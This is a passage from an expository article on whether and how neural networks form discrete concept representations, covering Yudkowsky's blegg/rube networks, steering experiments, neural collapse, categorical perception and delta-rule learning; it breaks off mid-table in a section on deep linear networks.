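# How Neural Networks Come to Represent Concepts as Discrete Units

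## What counts as a discrete concept representation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by arithmetic on long lists of continuous numbers. After training, many networks treat very different inputs as instances of one kind: thousands of photographs with hardly a pixel value in common all lead to the output "bird". What happens in between is less clear. Training may divide the network's internal numbers into separate states, one for each category, or it may leave a smooth continuum that only looks divided once somebody puts names on parts of it. A category here is a class of things in the world or in the data, such as birds or Mondays. A concept representation is whatever inside the network stands for a category and plays a part in later computation. (Philosophers often ask for more. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, reserves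 the word "concept" for elements that a thinker can recombine in deliberate, conscious thought.)

### Bleggs and rubes

*Neural Categories* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the toy example of a factory that sorts two kinds of object. The typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. The typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. A sorter who has seen some features of an object wants to predict the rest.

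Network 1 has one unit for each of the five features, and each unit is positive for the blegg value and negative for the rube value. Every pair of units is linked, which takes ten links. The network learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between units that are often active together. Network 2 has a sixth unit in the middle for the category, and each feature links only to that unit, which takes five links. With N features, the number of links grows in proportion to N² in Network 1 and to N in Network 2.

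The next object on the belt is furred and egg-shaped but reddish purple, which Yudkowsky scores as −2/3 on colour. Nobody has checked whether it glows or which metal it contains. For simplicity, every link has strength 1. In Network 1, the glow unit receives −2/3 + 1 + 1 = 4/3 from the observed features and turns positive. The metal unit does the same, and the two then reinforce each other. In Network 2, the central unit receives the same 4/3, turns positive, and sends a positive signal to the glow and metal units. Both networks predict that the object glows and contains vanadium.

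The central unit adds no new predictions for objects like these. Yudkowsky argues for it mostly on grounds of speed and economy. Network 2 produces its output in one pass, whereas Network 1 has to settle and may oscillate on the way. Network 1 also double-counts evidence, since a higher estimate for glow raises the estimate for vanadium, which raises the estimate for glow again.

The drawback is that Network 2 treats the features as independent of one another given the category, an assumption statisticians call naive Bayes. Suppose that red objects never glow, even though red furred ones are otherwise ordinary bleggs. Network 1 can store that fact in its direct link between colour and glow, if the link is strong enough for red to outweigh the other features. Network 2 has no such link, so it can't store the fact. Yudkowsky thought this loss was small, because we rarely meet an animal halfway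 between a cat and a dog, and he guessed that the brain is closer to Network 2. A much later commenter on *Neural Categories* calls the essay's background assumptions dated, because they come from a time when people expected good networks to look like hierarchical logic circuits. Another commenter replies that one system can have both kinds of link.

Some evidence from real networks supports the mixed answer. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told four small language models (networks that continue text) that, for example, dogs are "daxable", a made-up property, and asked whether corgis are daxable too. If the models infer from category membership, every kind of dog should inherit the property equally, but if they infer from resemblance, typical dogs should inherit it more readily, as should lookalikes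 that are not dogs. The models' answers matched category membership 79 to 90% of the time, but "yes" also became more probable as resemblance rose.

The team then located the part of the models' activations that carried the judgement "B is a kind of A" and swapped it between prompts. With resemblance measured from human judgements, the swap had the predicted effect in 80 to 85% of balanced cases, but in only 63 to 67% of cases where membership and resemblance diverged. These models therefore contain something like a category, but it is much messier than the hub of Network 2.

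### Layers, training and steering

The units in a trained network aren't labeled with concepts, so researchers have to look for the ones that represent them. A network is a stack of layers, each of which applies learned weights and a simple non-linear function to a list of numbers. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, often several thousand in all. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes each layer as re-expressing its input along new axes, and learning as the search for good axes. The top layer typically has a few informative axes, such as the category of an object.

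The search usually proceeds by gradient descent. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, commonly −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.2 costs 1.61 and a p of 0.9 costs 0.11. The training program works out how the loss L would change if each weight w rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

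w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this step over many examples. No term in such a loss requires a category unit. If one forms, it is because it helped lower the loss, or because the data or the network's design favoured it.

Most current language models are transformers, in which an activation called the residual stream passes through all the layers. Each layer computes a function f of the stream x and adds the result to it, so that x(next) = x + f(x). Information about the word "Monday" from an early layer can therefore persist to the last layer, and a later layer can add a correction that cancels an earlier change.

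To find out whether a pattern in the stream does any work, researchers use steering: they change the activation while the network runs and watch what happens downstream. The simplest version, which Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, call linear steering, adds a fixed vector. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steer between days of the week. They average the activations from sentences that mention Monday, do the same for Tuesday, and add the difference to the activation a that a Monday sentence produced:

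x = a + (Tuesday average − Monday average)

Suppose experimenters take a network's activations for a sentence about another day and shift them by the difference between that day's activations and Tuesday's. If the later layers then compute as they would for a Tuesday sentence, the difference carries information that the network uses. Experimenters can also apply only part of the shift to test whether the later computation changes abruptly or gradually.

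### Localist and distributed codes

A localist code gives a category its own neuron, like the central unit of Network 2. A distributed code represents the category as a pattern over many neurons, each of which may take part in many other patterns. Either kind of code can be discrete (made of separate states, with little that is meaningful between them) or graded (varying by degree, so that intermediate activations carry intermediate meanings).

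A representation can be discrete without being localist, as in Network 1. Suppose all five of its units are free to change after the purple egg has gone by. Once the other four are positive, the colour unit receives +4 and turns positive too. With equal links, the network has only two resting states, all five units positive or all five negative, and any other pattern settles into one of them. The code is therefore discrete, even though no single unit stands for "blegg". A single neuron whose output climbs steadily with temperature is localist but graded.

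Concepts can remain equally separate in activation space even when they don't have their own neurons. Suppose the activations for cats cluster around (1, 0) and those for dogs around (0, 1), with one neuron per animal. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, the clusters move to around (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons help represent both animals. The distance between the clusters is still 1.41. Rodriguez and colleagues had to learn a rotation because the variable they were looking for need not line up with individual neurons.

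### Four tests of discreteness

People who call a representation discrete may have quite different properties in mind, and a network can have some of them without the rest.

*Separation* means that the activations for different categories form clusters, with gaps between them that are wide compared with the spread inside each cluster. This is a stricter criterion than separability. If values are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the category changes at zero, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a category from activations) can classify them perfectly, even though there is no gap between the categories.

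Clustering methods need similar care. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations with a mixture of up to 32,000 regions, in which

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

μₖ is the centre of region k, and Wₖz is a continuous displacement within it. Many of the regions have a recognisable theme, but a mixture that large could divide a smooth cloud of points into regions about as easily as a clumped one, so any gaps between regions must be measured separately. That measurement should also use new inputs, because *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that separation can degrade for unseen, shifted or ambiguous concepts. Separated activity also does not imply separate groups of neurons. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes brain recordings in which different types of response occupied distinct subspaces while the neurons formed a continuum.

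To test for *boundaries*, an experimenter prepares inputs in equal steps from one category to another, such as pictures of a cat gradually turning into a dog, and measures how far apart neighbouring activations are. The distances stay roughly even in a graded code but jump at the category border in a discrete one. Psychologists call the human version categorical perception. English speakers hear a categorical difference between /r/ and /l/, but Shea points out that they can do so without any concept of /r/ that figures in deliberate thinking, so a boundary effect is weak evidence for a concept in the philosopher's sense. A category with sharp borders can still have more and less typical members. A penguin, for example, is a bird but a poor example of one. In the extreme case, which researchers call neural collapse, the activations for all examples of a class converge on nearly one point.

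*Stability* asks whether later layers ignore or undo small changes. If f stands for the later layers and δ for a small nudge to the activation x, the quantity to measure is

s = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The layers squeeze nearby activations together where s is small and stretch them apart where s is large. Finlayson and colleagues measure stability by how much the layers squeeze or stretch different parts of the space relative to each other. Researchers speak of stable regions when s is low around the activations that real inputs produce and high between them.

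A network can pass the separation test and fail this one. Suppose that cats produce the one-number activations −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9, and dogs produce 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The gap between the clusters is 1.8 and each cluster is 0.2 wide, which is about as clean as separation gets. Feed the same activations to two possible later layers, one that multiplies by 3 and one that computes tanh(5x), a function that flattens out near −1 and 1. Then steer from cat to dog in equal steps:

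| Steered activation | Output of 3x | Output of tanh(5x) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.00 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

With the multiplying layer, changing an activation by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, whether the activation starts inside a cluster or in the empty space between clusters. Half a step towards "dog" therefore has half the effect of a full step, even though the clusters are real. With tanh(5x), moving the activation from 1.0 to 0.9 changes the output by about 0.0002, while moving it from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by 0.46. The activations are the same in both cases, so a scatter plot of them cannot show how the rest of the network treats the space between clusters.

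*Identity* asks whether the same unit recurs: in different contexts, in a second training run, and under a different method of analysis. Shea makes the first of these part of what a concept is, since somebody who thinks about birds on two occasions uses two instances of one type of representation. Recurrence across training runs is harder to count on. Bleggs already show that two systems can agree on predictions and differ inside, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner's hidden variable is nonetheless guaranteed to be a function of another's. They consider two ideal Bayesian learners that make the same predictions about some observable quantities, where each learner's hidden variables fully account for the dependence between those quantities. The guarantee holds exactly when the hidden variable meets two conditions:

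- Mediation: given the variable, the observables are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each observable on its own is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas qualifies because distant chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and any one chunk is enough to determine it. The bias of a die does not qualify. The rolls are independent given the bias, but a single roll gives little information about it. Redundancy is needed because the other learner could use one of the observables itself as its hidden variable, so any variable that is sure to carry over must be recoverable from that observable alone.

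A blegg unit nearly qualifies as long as almost every object is typical, but atypical objects such as purple eggs weaken the guarantee. The theorem allows for small errors in both conditions. However, it applies to ideal learners and does not show that gradient descent will find such a variable where one exists.

A code that fails these tests is not necessarily graded. Gupta and colleagues argue that continuity needs separate evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and have intermediate effects. The multiplying layer above meets only the second requirement, because no cat or dog produces an activation near zero.

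### Labels and tokens are discrete already

Most of the evidence shares a confound. An image classifier is trained to match each picture to a label from a fixed list. A language model processes and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no token between "Monday" and "Tuesday". If activations near the output fall into tidy groups, those groups may simply come from the list of labels or tokens.

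How much the gaps between regions reflect differences between words seems to depend on the model. Shafran and colleagues sorted their regions into narrow ones, which gather a constrained pattern such as the word "in" across many contexts, and broad ones, which cover a theme such as films or emotions. As they allowed more regions, those in Gemma-2-2B became mostly narrow, while those in Llama-3.1-8B stayed mostly broad even at 32,000 regions. The gaps between regions in Gemma may well come from differences between words.

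Gupta and colleagues tested the confound. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the seven days at layer 2 and found that the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they removed the 14 tokens for weekday names from the output, the effect shrank substantially, so part of it did come from the output words, but seven peaks remained. The steps were also sharper when they steered at layer 2 than at layer 28, close to the output. If the output vocabulary alone were responsible, we would expect the steps to be at least as clear at the late layer.

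That control covers only the output. Each weekday name is also a single token in the input, and the team steered along a path through averages taken at those seven tokens. A stricter test would keep the category fixed while varying the words, or use a quantity such as colour that has no natural list of values, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.

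## Training on labels: one point per class and stretched boundaries

Image classifiers are the simplest place to see how far a fixed list of labels can organise a network.

The output layer of a classifier has a weight vector wₖ for each class k. It computes a picture's score for class k as the inner product wₖ · h, where h is the activation of the last hidden layer, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, depends on how far that class's score exceeds the others. A network that classifies every training picture correctly can therefore still reduce its loss, so training usually continues.

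### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens after the error on the training data first reaches zero. In three network architectures, and on seven standard datasets, the last-layer activations drifted toward one very regular arrangement. The team named it neural collapse and described it by four properties:

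- Variability collapse: the activations of all training examples of a class converge on the class average.
- Equal angles: once the overall average is subtracted, the class averages have equal lengths, and every pair of them forms the same angle.
- Alignment: the output weights for a class point in the same direction as its average.
- Nearest average: the network's decision amounts to picking the class whose average lies closest to h.

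The usual measure of variability collapse divides the variance within classes by the variance between them:

ratio = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and Tr adds up the variances along all dimensions. In the earlier example of cats near −1 and dogs near 1, the variance within each class is about 0.0067 and the variance between the classes is 1, so the ratio is about 0.0067, whereas full collapse would bring it to zero.

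The angle follows from a short calculation. Let m₁ to m_K be the class averages after subtracting the overall average, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. They sum to zero, so

0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c, which gives c = −1/(K − 1)

With three classes the cosine is −0.5, and the averages point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. With ten classes it is about −0.11, or 96 degrees. No arrangement can place all the pairs further apart than this, because a squared length can't be negative. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

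In a fully collapsed classifier, categories are about as discrete as they could be, but the activations no longer reflect resemblance. The average activation for cats is exactly as far from the average for dogs as from the average for lorries, and an odd-looking cat has the same activation as a typical one. In the language models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, by contrast, resemblance still shifted the answers.

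### Why cross-entropy favours a simplex

Most explanations of collapse use the unconstrained-features model, which treats the last-layer activations as free variables (Tirer and Bruna, 2022, *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*). The model leaves out the pictures and all the earlier layers. The optimiser can choose any values for the last-layer activations and output weights, and it minimises the loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squares of those values. The penalty stands in for weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all of a network's weights slightly at each training step.

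Each class ends up at one point because any spread within the class raises the loss. With the output weights held fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of the activation h. For two cats with different activations, its value at the midpoint is therefore no higher than the average of its values at the two ends. The penalty on squared length is strictly lower at the midpoint than its average at the ends. Moving both cats to the midpoint therefore always lowers the total, which reaches its minimum only when all the cats have the same activation.

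The equal angles come from the margins, meaning the amounts by which the correct score exceeds each of the others. The loss for an example of class c is

loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−margin over class j)), summed over all j other than c

The exponential curve bends upward, so when two margins are equal, shrinking one raises the loss more than widening the other by the same amount lowers it. The loss for a given average margin is therefore lowest when all the margins are equal. For a given total squared length, the average margin is largest when each weight vector points along its own class's activation and the class activations sum to zero. If the margins are also equal, the vectors must have equal lengths and equal angles between them, which makes the arrangement a simplex.

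Suppose there are three classes, and all the vectors have length 1. If the classes are 120 degrees apart, the correct class scores 1 and the wrong ones score −0.5, so every example has a loss of log(1 + 2e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.37. If the classes are at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the two outer classes have a loss of 0.41 and the middle one has a loss of 0.55, for an average of 0.46. The loss would keep falling as the vectors grew longer, but the penalty stops their growth.

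*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that with cross-entropy and weight decay, the simplex arrangements are the only global minima of this model. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss still decreases in some direction, so there are no worse local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. But because the model leaves out the input images, the proof doesn't show how long a real network takes to reach a simplex arrangement, or whether it reaches one at all.

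### How far real networks get

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, studied when collapse begins. The main experiments trained a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Rupa counted the network as collapsed once the variance ratio fell below 0.01. In the baseline run, the network classified every training digit correctly from epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but after 200 epochs of cross-entropy the ratio was still about 0.1. Rupa then switched to squared-error loss, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and the ratio fell below 0.01 at epoch 310. In a separate run with 600 epochs of cross-entropy, the ratio never fell below 0.076.

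By the time of collapse, the average length of the last-layer activations had shrunk from about 27 to about 1.06. This final length hardly depended on how the training went, averaging 1.05 over 12 runs on the digits and varying by about 6%. The average is close to the 0.95 that a version of the unconstrained-features model with squared-error loss predicts for ten classes. Width and weight decay mostly affected when or whether collapse happened. Widening the layers from 128 units to 1,024 brought it forward from epoch 383 to epoch 257, while a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ prevented it. The length does depend on the architecture, since a residual network (one whose layers add to a running activation) collapsed at a length of 5.87 on the same digits.

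To test whether the short length causes the collapse, Rupa multiplied the weights of the final hidden layer by 0.3 in some runs and by 3 in others just before the squared-error phase. Either way, the length returned to between 1.05 and 1.10, and the timing of the collapse didn't change significantly. The loss seems to drive both the length and the spread, which would make the length a sign of collapse rather than its cause. The length is also an imprecise threshold, because at a looser cutoff of 0.05 for the ratio, the same type of network had a length of about 1.8. All of these results come from small image sets with ten classes. In an attempt with 100 classes, the network did not collapse.

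The evidence is more divided on pictures outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reported that a network trained on small photographs in ten classes showed the collapse on training data but not on test data. AIhub's interview *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) reported that it did occur on test data, though "at a much slower rate". *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* is the most sceptical, arguing that neither deep networks nor the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, supports the idea of one point per class. Part of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how long researchers train their networks and which pictures they examine afterwards. A single point per class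 is best understood as a limit that label training approaches, and many working classifiers may stop well short of it.

### A task that prefers a circle

The theory so far treats the classes as unrelated. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, study a task with closely related classes, addition on a clock with 97 hours. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. With 97 equally frequent classes, a simplex would fill 96 dimensions, but the trained network uses two. Its output weights are evenly spaced around a circle, and so are its embeddings, the vectors it learns for the input numbers.

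The team explains this as a trade-off between separation and complexity. They measure complexity by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for vectors of fixed length grows as they spread over more directions. For 97 classes and vectors of length 1, the comparison comes out as follows:

| | Circle | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions used | 2 | 96 |
| Cross-entropy, relative to the simplex | about 0.24 higher | 0 |
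| Nuclear norm of the output weights | √(2 · 97) ≈ 13.9 | √(97 · 96) ≈ 96.5 |

The circle has the lower total when the penalty on complexity exceeds 0.236 / 82.57, or about 0.0029. As the number of classes K grows, the simplex's advantage in cross-entropy levels off while the circle's saving in complexity keeps growing, so this threshold falls roughly as 1/K.

This result is compatible with the proof that a simplex is the only global minimum under weight decay, because the two assume different penalties. Weight decay on a single output layer does not favour the circle, since 97 vectors of length 1 have the same sum of squares however they are arranged. It amounts to a nuclear norm penalty when the output matrix is the product of two layers and weight decay acts on both. The calculation compares only two candidates and would give the same result for 97 unrelated classes. Addition is special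 because its inputs can generate the circle. The output weights settle into a plane first, and Tan and colleagues take that plane as their starting point. The gradient that reaches the embeddings is then confined to a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks any part of them outside it. Within the plane, the labels of the sums force the embeddings into equal steps around the circle.

Neighbouring classes are 3.7 degrees apart on the circle, compared with slightly more than 90 degrees in the simplex. The network still distinguishes 97 classes, but their positions now reflect how the numbers combine. Training on discrete labels therefore doesn't force a network to represent the classes as unrelated points.

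### More classes than dimensions

A simplex can also fail to form because the space has too few dimensions. K classes need at least K − 1. With four classes, the cosine between every pair would have to be −1/3, an angle of about 109.5 degrees. If one class points straight up in a plane, only two directions make that angle with it, one on each side, which leaves no direction for the fourth class. In three dimensions, the four classes fit as the corners of a tetrahedron.

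Next-token prediction breaks this condition in most language models. Each token in the vocabulary acts as a class, and vocabularies commonly have tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the last activation often has only several thousand dimensions. Two other conditions also fail, because some tokens are far more frequent than others and because the same text can continue in several ways, which keeps the training error above zero even for a perfect predictor.

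The transformer architecture doesn't prevent neural collapse. Rupa trained a small transformer on the ten digits, and its variance ratio levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) cites Wu and Papyan's *Linguistic Collapse* as evidence that neural collapse also occurs in large language models. These models have too few dimensions for a whole vocabulary to form an exact simplex. At most, each token's activations could tighten around their average while the averages spread out as evenly as the space permits.

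### When training moves on to new classes

Lanzillotta and colleagues study what happens to collapsed classes when a network learns new tasks. They trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, for example 100 classes of photographs divided into ten groups, and tested them on the old classes after each new task. They distinguish shallow forgetting, where the network's own outputs get worse on the old classes, from deep forgetting, where even a newly trained linear probe on the activations can no longer separate those classes.

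If no old examples remain in the training data after the switch, the averages of the old classes soon have almost no component in the subspace spanned by the current classes' averages, just like those of classes the network has never seen. What remains of an old class's average lies outside this subspace, where weight decay affects it but the new task's gradients do not. In the team's theory, this remainder is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the values in one of their main setups, it halves about every 69,000 steps.

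Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, largely prevents deep forgetting even when the store is small. The theory predicts that a store of any size keeps the distance between old classes from vanishing relative to their spread, although the proof assumes that replayed classes behave like a mixture of collapsed and unseen ones. Shallow forgetting is much harder to prevent, and the gap between the two closes only when nearly all the old data is replayed. This is partly because the few stored examples of each class collapse to almost a single point, and many different boundaries can separate so few points perfectly. The output layer learns one of these boundaries, which may cut through the much wider region occupied by old pictures that were not stored.

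The simplex stayed stable when a new task brought new kinds of pictures but kept the same labels, but it had to change to make room when the task added new labels. When each task had its own output layer, the classes collapsed within each task but formed no common geometry across tasks. Networks already trained on a large image collection showed hardly any deep forgetting, even with very little replay. So a category's activations can remain distinguishable long after the network has stopped using them correctly, and the position a category held at the end of one round of training can change in later rounds.

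### Stretched boundaries between categories

A classifier can have sharp category boundaries without collapsing each class to a single point. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) argue in *Categorical Perception* that training on labels stretches a network's activations where categories meet and compresses them elsewhere, as in human categorical perception.

The argument starts from noise. If the activation for a given input varies a little from one presentation to the next, the variation is harmless deep inside a category but can cause an error near the border. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal express this with Fisher information, which measures how rapidly a probability distribution changes as some quantity x changes. F_cat(x) measures how rapidly the probabilities of the categories change as the input x changes, and F_code(x) measures how rapidly the noisy activations change. For a large number of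 units, the best code for telling categories apart minimises

cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

where p(x) is how often each input occurs. Sensitivity is worth most where F_cat is large, so a network with limited sensitivity should concentrate it there.

One test case has a single input dimension and two overlapping bell curves, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. The probability of the right-hand category is then 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)), which makes F_cat equal to 4 at the border and about 0.28 at x = 1. If inputs at these two points were equally common and the code were equally sensitive to both, a small increase in sensitivity would reduce the loss about 14 times as much at the border as at x = 1. An ideal observer's ability to tell x from x + δx is |δx| · √F_code(x), so greater sensitivity at the border makes neighbouring inputs there easier to tell apart. The trained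 network's sensitivity peaked at the border, as predicted.

Handwritten digits are a more realistic test. To turn a 4 into a 9 gradually, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They moved in small steps from the list for the 4 to the list for the 9, because blending the pixels would have laid one digit on top of the other. They fed the resulting pictures to a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units and measured the distance between the activations for neighbouring pictures. Before training, the distances were roughly even, but after training they had a clear peak where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9. The original 4 and 9 came from the test set, so unlike much of the evidence for neural collapse, this effect doesn't depend on pictures that the network was trained on.

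The stretching was stronger in deeper layers, as shown by a sequence of pictures morphing between cats and dogs. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring pictures had clearly different activations only when they were on opposite sides of the cat–dog border. In the earliest layers, the difference between neighbours did not peak at the border and was largest where a tongue appeared in the animal's mouth. The tongue produced no such change in later layers. In a 16-layer network trained on photographs from a thousand classes, the first layers were barely more categorical than those of an untrained network, and the layers closest to the output were the most categorical.

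This pattern fits Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The output has to be categorical because the labels are, and each earlier layer does part of the conversion from input to category. The theory adds a reason why concentrating sensitivity at the border between categories is efficient. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the early layers of an image classifier to represent cats and dogs as discrete categories.

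### What labels leave open

Label training can explain why activations gather into separate groups and why small changes near a border matter more than changes elsewhere. But it doesn't explain where the categories come from, because people choose how many there are and which pictures belong to each before training starts. The standard mathematics of neural collapse also assumes that every class is equally common.

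How much labels change a network's representations depends on how clearly the categories already differ in the data. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) trained a small network first to reconstruct its inputs without labels, then to sort them into two labelled categories. Each input was a list of 10 to 100 features, each either 1 or −1. Some features always differed between the categories, and the rest were random. When most features followed the category, the labels barely changed the distances between activations, because the first phase had already separated the categories. With fewer informative features, the labelled phase moved the categories further apart and made each one more compact. With the fewest informative features, each category still became more compact, but the gain in separation shrank because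 the network had discarded so many dimensions that everything was closer together. Labels would add little for Yudkowsky's bleggs and rubes, whose features nearly all agree.

Networks can also develop a discrete code without being given a discrete vocabulary. In a signalling game, one network sends a message that another has to use. Earlier studies usually required the messages to consist of discrete symbols, but *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals* (2020) used a continuous channel, so the networks could send any value in between. Discrete messages still emerged. However, they were not compositional, meaning that they weren't built from meaningful parts as sentences are built from words. They therefore lacked the recombinable elements that Shea requires of a concept.

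## Learning from prediction error: categories acquired in steps

In the experiments above, people supplied the labels, but a network can also learn without them. It predicts something observable, such as the next moment of a sound or the properties of an animal, and adjusts its weights according to the prediction error.

### The delta rule

The simplest version is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Rescorla and Wagner proposed nearly the same rule for animal learning in 1972, with extra settings for how noticeable each cue is. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, set it out for a network with a layer of cues, a layer of outcomes and nothing in between. The network's expectation of an outcome is the sum of the weights from all the cues present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes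 its weight by the same amount:

change in weight = η · (target − expectation)

The target is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. The weights of absent cues don't change. For a single layer of weights, this update is gradient descent on half the squared error.

Suppose a light and a tone always come before food, the learning rate η is 0.1, and both weights start at zero. On the first trial the expectation is 0 and the error is 1, so each weight rises to 0.1. On the second trial the expectation is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so each weight rises to 0.18. On the third, each reaches 0.244. The error shrinks by a fifth with each trial. The weights level off at 0.5 each, because together they then fully predict the food.

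The result is very different if the light comes alone for the first 30 trials. Its weight climbs to 0.958, so when the tone is added, only 0.042 of error is left for the two cues to share. The tone's weight never rises above about 0.021. Psychologists call this blocking. Kamin found it in rats that had learned to expect a shock after a light and then learned almost nothing about a tone added to the light.

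A cue can lose weight even if food has followed it every time. If the light and tone again start at 0.5 each, and the light appears alone once, followed by food, the error is 0.5 and the light's weight rises to 0.55. When both cues next appear, the expectation is 1.05, which is too high, so both weights fall by 0.005, leaving the tone at 0.495. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, the light ends up near 1 and the tone near 0.

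The weights therefore depend on how much a cue adds to the prediction, not just on how often it accompanies the outcome. A feature that dogs share with rabbits, such as fur, becomes a weaker cue to "dog" than one that rabbits lack. But someone still has to give the network an outcome unit for "dog", so the delta rule in this form has the same limitation as training on labels.

### A model of infant hearing without phonemes

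One way around this is to use the sound itself as the outcome to be predicted. Nixon and Tomaschek (2021), in *Prediction and error in early infant speech learning*, trained a delta-rule network on a two-hour recording of a German mother playing and talking with her young daughter. The network had no units for phonemes, the consonants and vowels that linguists list for a language.

The network received the recording as overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, each divided into 104 frequency bands. Each combination of a band and a loudness level was a separate unit, which made about 28,000 units. At each step, the network used the first, second and fourth of four successive windows to predict the third. Neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds, so the second and fourth together contain all the sound in the third, which makes the task closer to filling in a gap than to forecasting.

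Nixon and Tomaschek compared the trained network with infants in an experiment where the infants hear a sound whenever they suck hard on a dummy. The infants gradually lose interest, but suck harder again if they notice that the sound has changed. In the network, the counterpart of noticing is a drop in expectation. The vowel of the German word "biete" raised a stronger expectation of its own components than the shorter vowel of "bitte" did, and vice versa. The same was true of "s" and "sh", with a larger difference.

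The more telling test used 20 small steps from one sound to the other. Expectation fell gradually for both pairs, with no jump at a border. When the researchers simulated a forced choice between the two vowels, the choice also shifted evenly. This agrees with an earlier study in which infants noticed changes within a vowel category as readily as changes across the border. For "s" and "sh", the simulated choice followed a bent curve, so a forced choice can change more sharply than the expectations behind it. Nobody had tested infants on that series.

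So the network did not need phonemes to distinguish speech sounds, and there is no sign that it formed any. It did need discrete input, because the learning rule works only with separate cues. Dividing the signal into units might itself have produced the gradual decline in weights, because sounds further apart share fewer units. Nixon and Tomaschek checked this by looking only at units that the two sounds did not share. The average weight still fell with distance, although the input did not indicate which units were acoustically close.

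Researchers disagree about whether infants have phonetic categories at this age. *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* points out that researchers often infer such categories from better discrimination of native sounds, even though the categories are difficult to learn from the speech infants hear. Some evidence from older children also counts against a simple link between error and learning. The delta rule predicts that a larger error produces more learning, but Gambi, Lelonkiewicz and Crepaldi (2024), in *Do Children (and Adults) Benefit From a Prediction Error Boost*, found little sign of this when 107 children aged 5 to 10 learned words from single exposures. They also could not replicate an earlier positive result in adults. I don't think these results refute the speech model, because one-shot word learning may depend on memory in ways that slow learning from sound does not.

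### Why depth produces steps

The networks described so far have one layer of weights. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how adding a second layer changes learning. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties through a hidden layer. Each layer is linear, meaning it only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new.

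A small example, adapted from theirs, has four items and seven properties:

| | Grows | Moves | Roots | Flies | Swims | Bark | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits such a table into a sum of modes:

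table = Σ s · u · vᵀ

In each mode, v gives every item a position on some distinction, u gives every property a position on the same distinction, and s is the mode's strength. (This s has nothing to do with the stability measure used earlier.) The modes of this table are:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
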